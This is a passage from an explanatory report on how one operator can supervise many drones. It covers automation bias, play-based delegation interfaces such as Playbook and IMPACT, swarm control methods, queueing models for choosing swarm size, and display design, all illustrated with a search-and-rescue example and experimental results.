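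The opposite failure is automation bias, in which people rely on the software and stop checking it. It becomes more likely as the software improves. If the rescuer receives 40 proposed routes an hour and one in 20 is wrong, she sees two bad ones every hour and stays alert. If one in 200 is wrong, she sees one every five hours, after approving nearly 200 good ones in a row. Requiring her to approve every route does not protect against bad ones if she approves them out of habit.

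A short veto period makes this worse. During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army ran its Patriot air-defence missiles under management by exception, and operators had about 15 seconds to overrule the computer. Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The 2007 review treats the case as automation bias, but it also reports that the displays were confusing and often wrong and that the operators lacked training. An operator might have failed to object even if she distrusted the computer, because she had no better information.

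Management by exception also weakens awareness in quiet periods. Drawing a route, or even approving one, makes the rescuer look at where the drone is going. When routes change without her, she is no longer regularly prompted to look, so when one goes wrong she has to work out the situation from the beginning. This would explain the higher awareness ratings under consent in the Ruff experiments, although the ratings only show how aware people felt.

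Software can also interrupt operators too often. In a 2010 experiment by Cummings and colleagues, an automated planner revised the plans for a mixed group of vehicles at three different rates. Operators had to read each new plan, even if it was only slightly better than the last, and rapid revisions raised their workload and lowered the performance of the whole system.

A designer can set the level of automation separately for each decision. Avoiding an imminent collision suits automatic action with a brief chance for the operator to veto it, because waiting is the worst option. A small change of route over an empty hillside can go ahead unless she objects, since she can reverse it a minute later. Dropping a rescue kit needs her approval because she can't undo it. The software should show her the reason for its choice, so that she can check the proposal faster than she could work out the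 answer herself.

### Whether old limits still apply

The researchers largely agree that all these numbers are specific to the systems that produced them, many of which are around twenty years old. The review assigned the automation levels after the fact, to studies with other purposes, and disclaims any specific maximum. Porat and colleagues call comparisons across such studies complicated and often inaccurate.

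Their own monitoring study supports the reply. The same people went from monitoring five aircraft to about fifteen when only the display changed. In the NASA study, some of the difficulty with five aircraft came from making the pilot use a stopwatch, a task a modern designer would automate. The Wing pilots supervising 76 delivery drones no longer handled navigation or most mission decisions, and their workload barely changed.

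Hancock and colleagues (2007) questioned the search for the number of aircraft one person can control. They argued that people may be adaptable enough to control several, but that being able to design for this does not mean designers should. The engineer John Senders answered that with suitable displays, handling more than one machine was useful and practical, and that for a flexible team the ratio of aircraft to operators became irrelevant. Practical need may limit the number of aircraft before human ability does. In an operational analysis of urban surveillance that Porat and colleagues cite, the first two aircraft brought most of the benefit, and the gain beyond four was negligible.

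In newer experiments, software handles more of the decision-making. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants work with four simulated aircraft that search for targets on their own, and a participant can photograph and classify anything the aircraft seem to have missed. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of research on software that explains itself, includes six studies in which people judge proposals, for example about which air, land or sea vehicle should defend a base. Judging proposals is a form of management by consent, so the old question of whether people really check them applies here too.

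The reply is therefore a reason to distrust an old limit, but it isn't evidence for a higher one. A supplier who claims that better automation has raised the limit should be able to show which decisions moved from the operator to the software, and what happened in trials when the software got one of them wrong.

Some of the difficulty comes from how the vehicles affect each other, and better autopilots may not remove it. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants coped fairly well with three aircraft but found more than six harder. The paper attributes this mainly to interactions between aircraft, which it says grow exponentially. The number of pairs grows more slowly than that but still faster than the number of aircraft, since three aircraft form three pairs and six form 15. To reduce the difficulty, the experimenters let participants group the aircraft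 into teams and manage each team's behaviour, so they no longer had to direct every aircraft individually.

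## Giving orders as plays and goals

An operator directing several aircraft at once needs orders that a whole group can carry out. Several research groups have built control stations that work like a sports team's playbook, in which the coach names a play and each player already knows roughly what to do. In these stations, a play is a named, pre-defined group behaviour that the operator calls and adjusts. The screen she uses to do this is one kind of delegation interface, which lets her hand over tasks in as much or as little detail as she likes.

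### How Playbook works

Christopher Miller, of the American firm Smart Information Flow Technologies, and his colleagues built a series of prototypes called Playbook. He and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman later argued for the general approach of treating the software as a capable subordinate. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five things a supervisor can give a subordinate, each of which creates a different duty. The examples here apply them to the rescuer.

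| What the operator gives | Example | What the software must do |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | "Keep the walker in view" | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| A plan | "Circle the barn, then follow the track" | Carry out the steps whatever comes of them, or report that it can't |
| Something to avoid | "Stay off the ridge" | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | "One drone must see the back door" | Include it, or report that it can't |
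| A policy | "Search time matters more than battery life" | Choose the options that score best |

Drones given a goal behave differently from drones given a plan when the situation changes. If the walker leaves the barn, drones given the goal will follow him, while those given the plan will keep circling the empty building until the next step is due.

Playbook uses a task model shared by the operator and the automation, so that an order has the same meaning for both. The model breaks each task down into smaller ones. Miller's prototype for combat drones included a play for attacking an airfield, which consists of flying in, attacking and flying out, and may also include suppressing air defences. Flying in consists of a take-off and one or more legs, in formation or dispersed. Tasks are broken down until they become actions that the aircraft's control software can perform.

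The operator chose the play and marked a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. She could then press a "Finish Plan" button or go down a level and set some details herself, such as the formation. A planner filled in the rest, and rejected the order if no workable plan existed, for example if the target was beyond the aircraft's fuel range. As few as five selections produced a viable plan for several aircraft.

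This prototype was a tool for planning before take-off. Miller acknowledged that operators could not define new plays, and that the software accepted plans and things to include, but not yet goals or things to avoid. Calling plays in flight also requires the planner to account for what an aircraft is already doing. For example, it should not give a circling aircraft a plan that begins with take-off.

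### One play from call to failure

Suppose the rescuer sees movement near a barn and wants three drones to watch it for an hour while the rest of her fleet keeps searching. She has six fully charged drones at her base for the job. Each can fly for 30 minutes and needs 5 minutes to reach the barn and 5 to return, so it can watch for 20 minutes. Recharging takes 40 minutes.

1. **She calls the play.** She selects "Watch", clicks on the barn, and enters three drones and one hour. She leaves open which drones go, how high they fly and where each one circles.
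2. **The planner expands it.** In the task model, watching consists of flying to the place, circling with the camera on it, handing over to a relief drone and returning.
3. **The planner checks it.** Three positions for an hour need nine turns of 20 minutes. She has six drones, and none can recharge in time for a second turn. The planner reports that the order is impossible and offers three drones for 40 minutes or two for the full hour.
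4. **She adjusts it.** She takes three drones for 40 minutes, requires one of them to see the back door, and bans flight over the ridge because a helicopter is working there. The planner moves all three circles to suit, and she approves the result without touching a waypoint.
5. **The drones carry it out.** When a gust pushes one off its circle, software that handles momentary adjustments brings it back. She doesn't need to know.
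6. **Something fails.** Ten minutes into the watch, one camera stops working. The planner can launch a relief drone early, which leaves that side of the barn unwatched for 5 minutes now and another 5 at the end. It reports this, and she decides whether to accept the gaps or take a drone from the search.

Miller's prototype could do the first three steps and part of the fourth. The last step depends on monitoring during flight, which he described as a function of real-time systems that were still in development.

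Instructing three drones one by one would take the operator about 30 seconds, at 10 seconds each. Calling the play and reading the plan might take 15. The larger saving comes later, because she doesn't have to remember to send the relief drones. The NASA pilots with five Reapers lost most of their efficiency on this kind of task, with no alarm to mark when time was up.

### RoboFlag

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) provided some of the first experimental evidence for plays. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the condition, they could direct the robots with plays, waypoints or both.

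In the first of three experiments, the opponents switched unpredictably between attack and defence. People with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, people did best when they could mix plays with waypoints, although they rated their workload slightly higher. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how abstract an order could be and in whether a play could go to one robot or to several. Flexible interfaces beat restricted ones with four robots but not with eight.

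This result is awkward because the idea's main attraction is that it should help with larger fleets. Deciding how to give an order takes thought, and people controlling eight robots may have had no attention to spare. *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* (Furukawa, 2005) treats this as a trade-off between flexibility and mental workload. The RoboFlag team's simulation of the operator closely matched the workload changes they measured across interfaces. However, a player with eight robots also faced eight opponents, so the game may have become harder for reasons unrelated to the interface. A unit choosing an interface should test it at the intended fleet size, alongside a version with fewer options.

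### Plays against manual control

In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), six pairs of young men who played a lot of video games shared three or five simulated aircraft. One partner watched the entrance of a building in town and the other watched a suburban road. They marked civilian vehicles and tracked military ones. If a military vehicle acquired a gun, they confirmed its identity with a second aircraft's camera and then attacked it. Answering chat messages was their lowest priority.

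Each pair worked under three conditions: manual control, tools for managing the cameras, and three plays. One play was for watching a point and another for watching a road. The third aimed the cameras and readied a laser and a weapon for an attack, but a person still had to fire the weapon.

| | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, share of maximum | 62% | 48% | 66% |
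| Accuracy in attacking armed vehicles | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to attack in town | 65 s | 32 s | 33 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked correctly | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |

Fern and colleagues write in their abstract that plays performed better overall, but the advantage over manual control in the overall score was not statistically significant. Plays clearly helped with the tasks they were designed for, halving the time to attack in town and raising the share of civilian vehicles marked. Tracking accuracy, which no play was designed to improve, did not differ between the conditions. People with plays left more chat messages unanswered, although they answered the others faster.

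The plays also helped no more with five aircraft than with three. The overall score was higher with five, but by a similar amount in every condition. Each mission lasted only eight minutes and the twelve participants had no military or flying experience, so the result is weak evidence about trained crews. Rated workload was about the same throughout. The participants rated the camera tools and the plays equally useful, with an average of 6.75 out of 7 for each, although they scored worst with the tools, so operators' opinions of a new interface evidently can't replace measurements of their performance with it.

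### When no play fits

A play that does not fit wastes the time spent calling it. Suppose the rescuer takes 15 seconds to call a play and read the plan, and if the plan is useless, she has to instruct each drone by hand, which takes 10 seconds per drone. With three drones, calling the play saves time on average only if it fits more than half the time (15/30). With eight drones, it has to fit only about one time in five (15/80). A mediocre set of plays may therefore save time with a large group but waste it with a small one.

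The calculation assumes that she notices the misfit. Researchers working on Playbook for the US Army ran three experiments on "non-optimal play environments", their term for situations with no play, or only a poor one. They worried that people used to plays might become complacent, expect the play to work, lose practice or trust the automation too readily. People sometimes follow a machine against the evidence. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) cites an emergency evacuation experiment in which participants followed a robot to the exit even when it took a roundabout route.

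When plays don't fit the work, the signs appear in the logs. Operators call a play and override it within seconds, or keep using the same play for jobs it was not written for. If they use the "Watch" play for everything from guarding a bridge to following a car, the unit probably needs another play.

When no complete play fits, a Playbook operator can go down a level in the task hierarchy and assemble the order from smaller tasks already modelled in the software. She keeps the planner's help with routes and timing, which she would lose if she specified waypoints directly. But she still needs manual control for any task that nobody has modelled.

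### IMPACT and a dozen vehicles

The US Air Force Research Laboratory led the development of IMPACT, a control station that lets one person call plays for a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. Its software allocates vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (Draper, Calhoun and colleagues, 2017) reports evaluation results that support IMPACT's effectiveness for managing a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base.

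An operator who managed twelve vehicles effectively using plays might have done as well with a conventional control station. To measure how much the plays contributed, the same operators would have to defend the same base with and without them. Base defence also suits plays unusually well, because designers know the gates, roads and buildings in advance and can prepare an order for each. The twelve vehicles may have been carrying out only a few plays, leaving the operator only a few things to follow.

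Plays have also been used outdoors. The commander of the DARPA exercise chose a play and made small adjustments to it, according to Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*.

### Ordering tasks instead of vehicles

With a play, the operator still decides what a group should do. She can delegate more by writing a list of tasks and letting the vehicles divide them up. An experiment published in 2014 compared this with the usual method of assigning tasks to each vehicle. The task list gave significantly better overall performance, which also held up better as workload increased. Experience with video games improved people's results, but a small amount was enough to help.

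The operator's work grows differently under the two arrangements. Suppose the rescuer has 20 places to search. If she assigns each place to a particular drone, she makes 20 decisions and has to revisit some of them whenever a drone breaks down or a new one arrives. If she instead lists the places and their priorities, the software reassigns the places whenever the fleet changes. Her work then depends on the number of places and how often her priorities change.

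The operator can still contribute after listing the goals. In *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues (2012) tested a network of simulated vehicles that searched for, tracked and neutralized targets. The vehicles divided the work through a decentralized planner, with no central computer assigning every job, and a person guided them through a goal-based interface. The person's guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, but it did not significantly improve tasks that required fast, precise calculation.

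"Up to 50%" is the largest gain, and the average may have been much smaller. The pattern still makes sense, because a planner that uses only distances and fuel will treat two empty slopes alike, while the rescuer may know that the walker was heading for a lake. She has no such advantage over the planner in working out the shortest route between twelve points.

Letting the operator state goals for everything may go too far. In a recent study of an uncrewed naval vessel, experts compared delegating only tasks, delegating only goals, and a mixture that changed with the stage of the decision. They judged the mixture closest to operational, regulatory and technical reality, but the study did not test crews using any of the three designs.

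### How often to ask about a new schedule

As events change, a planner can nearly always find a slightly better schedule, so its designers must decide how often to show the operator a new one. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* describes the experiment, mentioned earlier, that tested three rates of replanning. The experimenters reasoned that planners are brittle, meaning they can fail in circumstances their designers did not foresee, so a person has to work with them closely, but that this close work can itself overload the person.

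If judging a new schedule takes the rescuer 12 seconds and one arrives every 30 seconds, schedules take up 40% of her time. Her four drones already take up 67%, for a total of 107%, which is more than she can handle. One new schedule every two minutes would take up 10%, for a total of 77%, which is still above the 70% at which performance fell in several studies. She would need fewer drones, or a planner that sends a new schedule only when the improvement justifies 12 seconds of her attention.

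Whether one schedule is better than another depends on the priorities given to the planner. Miller's policy orders make these priorities explicit by assigning points to each rule, and the software adds up the points for each option. Suppose the rescuer gives 10 points for each slope searched and subtracts 3 for each drone that returns with a nearly empty battery. A schedule that covers four slopes and leaves two batteries nearly empty scores 34, while one that covers three slopes and leaves none nearly empty scores 30. If she subtracts 6 points per battery instead, the first schedule scores 28 and the second ranks higher.

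Designers usually fix such weights in advance, which makes the planner hard to understand and slow to adapt when priorities change. In one simulation, operators could change the planner's objectives during the mission. Some could choose only a single objective, while others could choose any combination of equally weighted ones. Operators rated their performance and confidence highest when they could combine objectives, and they also had better situation awareness. Letting the operator change the weights could also reduce the number of prompts, since she could correct the cause of a bad schedule once instead of rejecting one schedule after another.

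### Orders in ordinary language

Miller's operator may be exploring a building, keeping in touch with headquarters or avoiding fire, and has no hands free for menus. Speech is an obvious alternative, and a language model can turn a loosely worded sentence into a structured order. For example, it can turn "Get three up over that barn and keep them off the ridge" into a "Watch" play that specifies the number of vehicles, the place to watch and the area to avoid. The Pentagon's orchestrator programme is pursuing such software.

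According to Miller, a language for delegation must be easy to use, suit different situations and amounts of available time, and express tasks, goals and constraints directly. Most importantly, the supervisor and the subordinate must share it. Ordinary speech is easy for the operator, but the software may misinterpret it, for example by matching "that barn" to the wrong barn on its map.

Playbook's feasibility check catches only some of these errors. The planner will reject the order if the wrong barn is out of range, but otherwise the order passes every check and three drones fly to the wrong place. The software may also add a detail she never gave, such as a time limit, or leave out the ridge. The missing ridge is the hardest error to catch, because nothing in the displayed order will look wrong unless she remembers to check for the ridge.

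The operator therefore has to check the meaning herself, and how the software presents the order affects how easily she can do so. If a voice repeats "watching the barn with three drones", she can't tell which of the two barns it means. A map that highlights the chosen barn, draws the three circles and shades the forbidden ridge lets her compare the software's interpretation with what she meant. The map should also mark which details came from her and which the software filled in. Pilots similarly read back clearances so that air traffic controllers can correct mistakes.

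Software that interprets 98% of orders correctly still gets one wrong every 100 minutes on average if the rescuer gives 30 an hour. If she catches nine out of ten of those errors on the map, a wrong order gets through about once in 17 hours of work. Automation bias may lower her catch rate over the weeks, so it helps to require confirmation only for orders she can't easily reverse, as with the software's own proposals.

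Anyone judging a supplier's claim about spoken orders needs to know three things besides the share of orders understood:

- how many of the misread orders the operators caught before a vehicle moved
- how long an order took, including the time to check it, compared with the same order given through a menu
- where the test sentences came from

Tests should include speech like that of operators in the field, because developers tend to write clear sentences. An operator on a windy hillside may trail off, correct herself or use the wrong name for a drone. Testers should also repeat sentences, because a language model can interpret the same words differently from one time to the next.

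### Plans the operator can't follow

When the planner fills in much of the plan, the operator may not understand why, for example, drone 4 is flying away from the barn. Signs that a plan is opaque include a run of questions or status checks right after a play starts, and approvals that come too quickly for the operator to have read the plan.

Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that it makes no sense for the software to try to explain everything it does, since an operator who followed every action and the reason for it would save no effort by delegating. He proposes that the order should determine what the software reports. If the rescuer asked for one drone to see the back door, she needs to hear when the drone no longer can. She did not specify a height, so the software need not report a change of height unless it affects something she did specify.

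This depends on the order being complete. If the operator forgot to ask for a view of the back door, nothing in the order would prompt the software to report losing it. Explanations also may not be enough to make people trust automation appropriately. In one experiment on handing tasks between a person and automation, people relied on the automation more appropriately when they chose the time of the handover, but a more transparent display did not significantly increase their trust by itself.

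### Returning to manual control

An operator who finds plays unhelpful will go back to steering vehicles one at a time. This is sometimes the right decision, and the RoboFlag players did best when they could use both plays and manual control. But if she keeps steering by hand, the other drones wait while she guides one to the barn's back door, and her effective fleet shrinks to the one or two she can manage that way. This would appear in a log as a rising share of manual commands and longer waits for every other vehicle.

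Designers can make it easier to stop steering by hand. If the operator steers one of the three drones around the barn herself, the play can keep running for the other two and take the third back when she lets go. Designers also have to decide who changes the level of automation. Hussein and Abbass describe adaptable systems, in which the person decides, and adaptive ones, in which the software does. Critics object that adaptable systems give an already busy operator more decisions to make, and that adaptive ones take authority away from her. A mixed-initiative system combines the two, for instance by letting the operator decide unless time is very short, when the software can step in.

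Skill fades over months, so the loss won't show up in experiments that last minutes or hours. Hussein and Abbass associate a fixed level of autonomy with complacency and, in the long term, with a loss of skill. An operator who has called plays all year may steer badly on the day that no play fits, which is likely to be a difficult day. They propose varying the level of control. A unit could do this by having operators fly some routine tasks by hand during quiet watches. Regular drills in which a play fails without warning would show whether operators are taking longer to recover than they did when they finished training.

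## Steering a swarm as a single group

When the rescuer calls a play, a planner works out which drone does what, but a swarm can work without one. Each vehicle follows a few simple rules about its neighbours, and together these produce the movement of the whole group. Craig Reynolds wrote the best-known rules to animate flocks of birds in computer graphics. Each member avoids hitting its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and stays close to them. Drones that follow these rules fly as a flock without anyone assigning them positions.

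If the operator can direct the flock as if it were one vehicle, extra drones might require no extra effort from her. The claim that one person can manage 96 Atlas drones depends on this idea.

### How effort grows with the number of vehicles

Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, a survey of the field, borrow a measure from computer science. Programmers judge an algorithm by how fast its running time grows as its input gets larger. Command complexity applies the same test to the operator's effort as the number of vehicles, n, increases. There are three cases:

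- **Constant effort, written O(1).** The rescuer draws one search area on the map and the drones divide it among themselves. Drawing and revising it takes her 15 seconds a minute, however many drones there are.
- **Effort that grows with each vehicle, O(n).** She gives each drone its own strip, and each needs 10 seconds a minute. The fan-out equation belongs to this case.
- **Effort that grows faster than the number of vehicles, O(>n).** Several drones carry one heavy load on ropes, with no software to balance it. When a gust moves one drone, she has to correct them all. If each drone meets one gust a minute and each correction takes a second, n drones cost her n × n seconds.

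The table gives her effort in seconds per minute, so any figure above 60 is impossible.

| Task | 4 drones | 8 drones | 40 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search area for the whole group | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A separate strip for each drone | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| A shared load balanced by hand | 16 | 64 | 1,600 |

With four drones, the shared load takes less than half as much effort as the separate strips and hardly more than the single area. A trial with four would therefore not show that the shared load becomes unmanageable with eight. Command complexity describes how effort grows with fleet size, so researchers have to measure effort at several fleet sizes to find out which case applies.

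Few real missions keep the whole swarm together. If the rescuer splits her forty drones into four groups, and each group's area takes 15 seconds of her time per minute, she is fully occupied again. Her effort now grows with the number of groups, and faster if the groups get in each other's way. The fan-out equation applies to groups instead of drones. Kolling and colleagues expect most swarm operators to face this problem, because complex tasks usually require dividing the swarm. *A review of human swarm interaction* calls for more research on controlling "swarms of swarms" from a distance.

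### Four ways to influence a swarm

The survey divides the methods of control into four types, which designers can combine.

The simplest way to steer a swarm is to switch its algorithm. The operator picks a behaviour from a library, such as spreading out, gathering or flying in one direction, and every vehicle that receives the order switches to it. This resembles calling a play, but there is often no plan showing where each vehicle will end up, so the operator has to predict the result. In one experiment, people had 50 attempts at choosing whether a scattered swarm should disperse or gather to cover as much as possible of an area with obstacles. Their share of correct choices rose from 60%, little better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, to 80%.

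An operator can also keep the algorithm and change its parameters, such as the drones' speed or the distance between them. This is difficult because a parameter acts on each vehicle, while the operator wants a particular effect on the group. *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control* (Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen, 2021) describes a case with only two drones. They hover 100 metres apart until the operator sets the separation to 50 metres. They then fly toward each other at up to 10 metres per second and start to brake when they are 50 metres apart. If they can change speed by 10 metres per second every second, they stop 40 metres apart, back away, overshoot again and keep swinging between 40 and 60 metres. Halving that acceleration, which an operator might choose for smoother flight, doubles the swing, to between 30 and 70 metres.

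In larger groups, changing a parameter can change the kind of movement. One model of animal groups has each member move away from very close neighbours, align with those a little farther off and approach the more distant ones. The members mill about, circle in a ring or travel together, depending on the sizes of these three zones and how the group starts out. The survey found no detailed user studies of people controlling a swarm by changing such parameters, and designers usually set them before the mission.

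The third type changes the swarm's surroundings. The operator places a beacon, usually a virtual one, and any vehicle within its range adopts the behaviour she has assigned to the beacon. If the rescuer puts a "keep away" beacon on a power line, every drone that approaches will turn away, including any she launches later. She doesn't need to know where the drones are. But the beacon affects every vehicle in range until she removes it, so it can also divert drones she meant for something else. Researchers have used a related method, virtual versions of ants' scent trails, to control up to 50,000 simulated robots.

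Finally, the operator can steer one or a few leaders and let their influence spread through the rest. This gives her finer control, and in a small study, swarms with a human-steered leader searched for radiation sources significantly better than fully autonomous ones. But the method requires her continuous attention and a fast radio link. If the leaders' influence doesn't spread as she expects, the method fails and she may lose part of the group.

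Designers must decide whether the other vehicles should recognise the leader. People had better control over the swarm when the vehicles could recognise the leader, but the swarm coped better with large sensing errors when the leader looked like any other member and only shifted its neighbours' average speed and heading.

Saffre and colleagues conclude that steering a leader suits short periods, up to about one battery charge. For patrols lasting hours or days, they prefer to have the operator paint a region on a map and let the drones arrange their own flights and recharging. The rescuer could use both methods, painting the valley on the map for the afternoon and leading a few drones herself when someone reports a shout from the woods.

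### Selecting robots or placing beacons

Three of the survey's authors had already compared two of these methods in *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013), in which 32 people, mostly students, controlled simulated robots on a foraging task. Objects worth 1 to 50 points appeared at random places, about one every four seconds. Robots near an object collected its points gradually, and it lost value while no robot was collecting from it. The robots could see and communicate only over short distances and had to stay linked by radio to a base station.

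Both groups of participants had the same seven behaviours, which included stopping, moving to a point, spreading out and wandering at random. One group selected robots by dragging a rectangle around them, then assigned them a behaviour, a form of algorithm switching. The other group placed beacons. After 25 minutes of training, each person did seven five-minute missions on maps that ranged from open ground to cluttered rooms.

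| Missions with 100 robots | Selection | Beacons |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 779 | 627 |
| Orders per mission | 56 | 39 |
| Robots affected by each order | 10 | 30 |
| Changes of behaviour by individual robots | 428 | 1,027 |

Beacons needed fewer orders than selection but caused more than twice as many changes of behaviour. People whose beacons affected more robots per order tended to score lower (correlation -0.45), probably because the beacons caught robots already doing something useful. With selection, operators kept control of the same robots as the robots moved around.

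The experimenters also ran the missions with no operator. The simplest useful program had robots wander at random and stop at any object they detected. It averaged 847 points over all the maps, more than either group of people, but most of its lead came from the open map. On the maps with obstacles it scored 695, against 719 for people using selection and 590 for people using beacons. Two stronger programs, in which robots spread out by repelling each other, beat the average person on every map.

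The comparison favours the programs because their designers knew the exact task and every object was genuine. In a real search, someone has to decide whether a shape under a tree is a person. The people also had only basic behaviours to work with, and would have done better if the robots had stopped at objects on their own. The people's advantage was that their results hardly differed between the four maps with obstacles, while the results of most of the programs varied much more. The sensible design would leave the collecting to the robots and let the person redistribute them when an obstacle holds them up.

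Training might narrow the gap between the methods. An experienced operator who had helped program the system collected 72% of the available points on the open map by selection, and another collected 55% with beacons. The novices averaged 49% and 38%, respectively. Two people are too few to show how much practice is needed, but Kolling and colleagues suspect that beacons take more of it, because a badly placed beacon keeps doing harm.

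### Choosing the size of the swarm

Before giving any orders, the operator has to decide how many vehicles to launch, which is hard when a mission includes several kinds of job. Suppose the rescuer's swarm sweeps the valley in a line. When it finds a blocked track, five drones must stay behind to map it, and an injured walker needs ten to carry supplies and relay radio messages. If too few are free, the swarm moves on without doing the job.

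Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Determining Effective Swarm Sizes for Multi-Job Type Missions*, model a swarm as a queueing system. Each vehicle is a server, a job occupies several servers at once, and a job that can't start immediately is lost. Telephone engineers use the same kind of model to calculate how many callers will find every line busy.

Tests of the model used simulated swarms that crossed a grid of 10,000 cells containing three kinds of job. The three kinds needed 15, 5 and 10 vehicles, for the time the swarm took to travel an average of 2,500, 5,000 and 3,000 cells, respectively. The tests included 500 missions for each swarm size, without human operators.

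| Vehicles | Share dropped, 15 jobs | Share dropped, 30 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 42% | 56% |
| 70 | about 6% | 14% |

A calculation from the average load would suggest too small a swarm. With 15 jobs, the expected number of busy vehicles, if the swarm dropped nothing and the mission went on indefinitely, is the sum over the three kinds of job of arrival rate × duration × vehicles needed:

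$$0.0005 \times (2500 \times 15 + 5000 \times 5 + 3000 \times 10) \approx 46$$

Yet a swarm of 70 dropped 6% of the jobs because some jobs arrived close together. The operator's own calls queue for the same reason.

In Chandarana and colleagues' model, the share of dropped jobs falls roughly exponentially as vehicles are added, so a fixed number of extra vehicles halves it each time. Based on their simulated results, that number is about 14 vehicles with 15 jobs and 20 with 30 jobs. Their statement that operators must increase the swarm exponentially to reduce the share of dropped jobs therefore overstates how many vehicles are needed.

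Adding vehicles can even increase the number of dropped jobs. If every job needs ten drones, a swarm of 25 can do no more jobs at once than a swarm of 20, but its line is wider, so it finds jobs about 25% faster and drops more of them. Chandarana, Hughes and colleagues, in *Planning and Monitoring Multi-Job Type Swarm Search and Service Missions*, extended the model to include this effect and tested whether it helped people plan. Twenty-four participants chose swarm sizes for five missions. Each vehicle added 10 penalty points, each dropped job 30 and each unsearched cell 5. Half of the participants could see the model's predictions, and they chose significantly smaller swarms with lower total penalties. They also took longer, at 154 seconds per decision against 112 for the other half.

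*Swarm Size Planning Tool for Multi-Job Type Missions* (Chandarana, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar benefit from an earlier test with twenty people, in which a prediction tool halved the cost and cut the missed area by a factor of seven. Both experiments gave the participants exact job rates, which a rescuer would have to guess.

### Letting the swarm settle

An order to a swarm takes time to work through the group, and a second order that arrives too soon can split it. Suppose the rescuer's drones fly 30 metres apart and lose contact with each other beyond 60 metres. Each sharp turn stretches the widest gap by 20 metres, and the drones then close it at 2 metres per second. If she waits ten seconds between turns, the gap never exceeds 50 metres. If she orders a second turn after two seconds, the gap is still 46 metres and stretches to 66, so the swarm splits and the drones on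 the far side may never receive her next order.

Sycara (2016) calls this effect neglect benevolence, because delaying the next order can improve the swarm's performance. Neglect tolerance assumes the opposite. An operator who checks a settling swarm as often as possible may therefore do worse than one who attends to something else.

Waiting before giving a new order can also make a swarm reach a new formation sooner. Suppose the drones are 100 metres apart and have been ordered to close to 20, and the difference between their actual and ordered spacing halves every 7 seconds. The rescuer now wants a spacing of 60 metres. If she orders it at once, the difference is 40 metres, and 35 seconds later the drones are still more than a metre off. If she waits 7 seconds, they reach 60 metres on their way to 20, and she can order them to hold that spacing. The best moment for the new order is therefore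 partway through the first manoeuvre. In practice the drones would overshoot a little, since they can't stop instantly.

The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes experiments on whether people can find the best time to give a swarm an order. Walker and colleagues had people search for targets with a swarm and found that those who gave orders frequently did worse than those who let the swarm adjust between orders. This was the first evidence of neglect benevolence, the benefit of leaving a swarm alone for a while before giving it a new order. The frequent orders may not have caused all of the difference, because operators may also give more orders when their swarm is already in trouble. Nagavalli and colleagues then proved that the effect exists in a broad class of simple control systems and developed a way to calculate the best time to give an order.

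In a later experiment, people watched a swarm move from random positions toward one formation and chose when to order a second one. They learned to approximate the best time during the experiment. That time is hard to recognise by watching the drones, but a display that used the control algorithm to guide the choice seemed to help.

The experiment used a single, repeated task in simulation, with one swarm to watch. An operator with several groups could instruct one while another settles, but she would have to return to the settling group at the right moment. A marker on each group showing when it is ready for a new order would save her from having to remember when to return.

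### What the operator sees

A map can show every drone as a dot, or it can summarise the group with its centre, its outline or shading that shows its density. For steering, the summary may be enough. In one experiment described in the survey, some operators of a foraging swarm saw the position of every robot, while others saw only the swarm's estimated centre and average heading, which the robots calculated among themselves. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly. The summary display needed far less data, which matters over a weak radio link.

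The same summary could hide a broken drone. If one drone in a swarm of forty stops and falls 400 metres behind, the centre of the swarm shifts by only 10 metres. An outline would reveal the straggler as a long spike. But if a drone in the middle of the group loses its camera and keeps flying with the others, neither the outline nor the density map changes. To find it, the rescuer needs a dot for each drone, preferably one that changes colour when something is wrong.

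There is less evidence on finding faults than on steering. Porat and colleagues' health-monitoring results support alerts for individual vehicles. Kolling and colleagues consider it an open question what a swarm operator needs to see, and they describe no comparison of outlines and density maps for finding faults.

In a related test within the planning experiment by Chandarana and colleagues, participants watched a mission and judged whether it had too few vehicles, too many vehicles or more jobs than expected. One group saw running totals, and the other saw graphs of progress alongside the model's predictions. People with only totals tended to blame any dropped job on too few vehicles, even when unexpected jobs were the cause. The paper describes the graph group as significantly more accurate, but its table gives a p-value of 0.172 for correct decisions, which is not significant. A fair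 number of people in both groups also failed to notice that the swarm had met more jobs than planned, although the screen showed it, so they probably needed an explicit warning.

Late reports affect steering as well. If the drones fly at 10 metres per second and their positions arrive five seconds late, the map shows them 50 metres from where they are. The rescuer orders a turn, sees no response and orders it again, so the swarm turns too far. She should have waited, as in neglect benevolence, but the display led her to think that her first order had failed. In the experiments the survey describes, people performed worse as the delay increased, and a display that predicted the swarm's movement reduced this effect. Such a display should mark its positions as estimates, because a drone that has crashed may appear to keep flying until its next report fails to arrive.

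### Testing the claim of scale invariance

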